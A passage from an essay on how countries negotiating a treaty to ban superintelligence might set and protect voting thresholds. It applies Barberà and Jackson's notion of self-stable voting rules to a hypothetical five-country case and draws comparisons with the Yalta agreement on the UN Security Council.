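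This uncertainty is small for superintelligence. Governments already know that American and Chinese companies lead, which countries supply the chips, and roughly who would have to give up the most under a ban. Some of this could still change, because governments change, as Poland's did in 2015, a leading country can fall behind, and a frightening accident could make a keen country wary. Negotiators could increase the uncertainty by agreeing that a rule will take effect only in fifteen or twenty years, when today's ministers will have retired. But that would leave open who decides in the meantime, and somebody may build superintelligence before the rule takes effect.

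In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under it to replace it. In the example, a simple majority is not self-stable, because the three wary countries can use their three votes to raise the threshold to four. Unanimity isn't either, because all five countries do better with a threshold of four and would agree to lower it. A threshold of four is self-stable, because the two keen countries would like a lower one but need four votes to change it (own application, considering only thresholds of three or more).

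The default matters here too. Suppose superintelligence is legal, and the same five countries are choosing the threshold for imposing a ban. The wary countries now prefer a threshold of three, a simple majority, and the keen ones prefer four. Both rules are self-stable, because the two keen countries can't raise the threshold from three and the three wary ones can't lower it from four (own calculations). Whichever of the two rules the founders start with will last, although a majority of the members prefer the lower threshold.

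Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions that use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. If the five countries needed three votes to lift the ban but four to amend the voting rule, the three wary countries could no longer raise the threshold, and the simple majority rule would remain. A superintelligence treaty could protect its voting rule in the same way, which would make the rule stable but not necessarily fair. A rule can last because nearly everyone accepts it, or because the governments that reject it lack the votes to change it, and those governments may leave the treaty.

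Self-stability also assumes that the members and the first rule have already been chosen. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's first voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, two months before delegates from fifty countries began debating the UN Charter in San Francisco. The United States and China could likewise agree on a rule for superintelligence and offer it to everyone else. Other governments would then have to choose between a rule they considered unfair and no rule at all. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be in a stronger position than most smaller states were in 1945, because a ban would depend on their chip equipment and factories.
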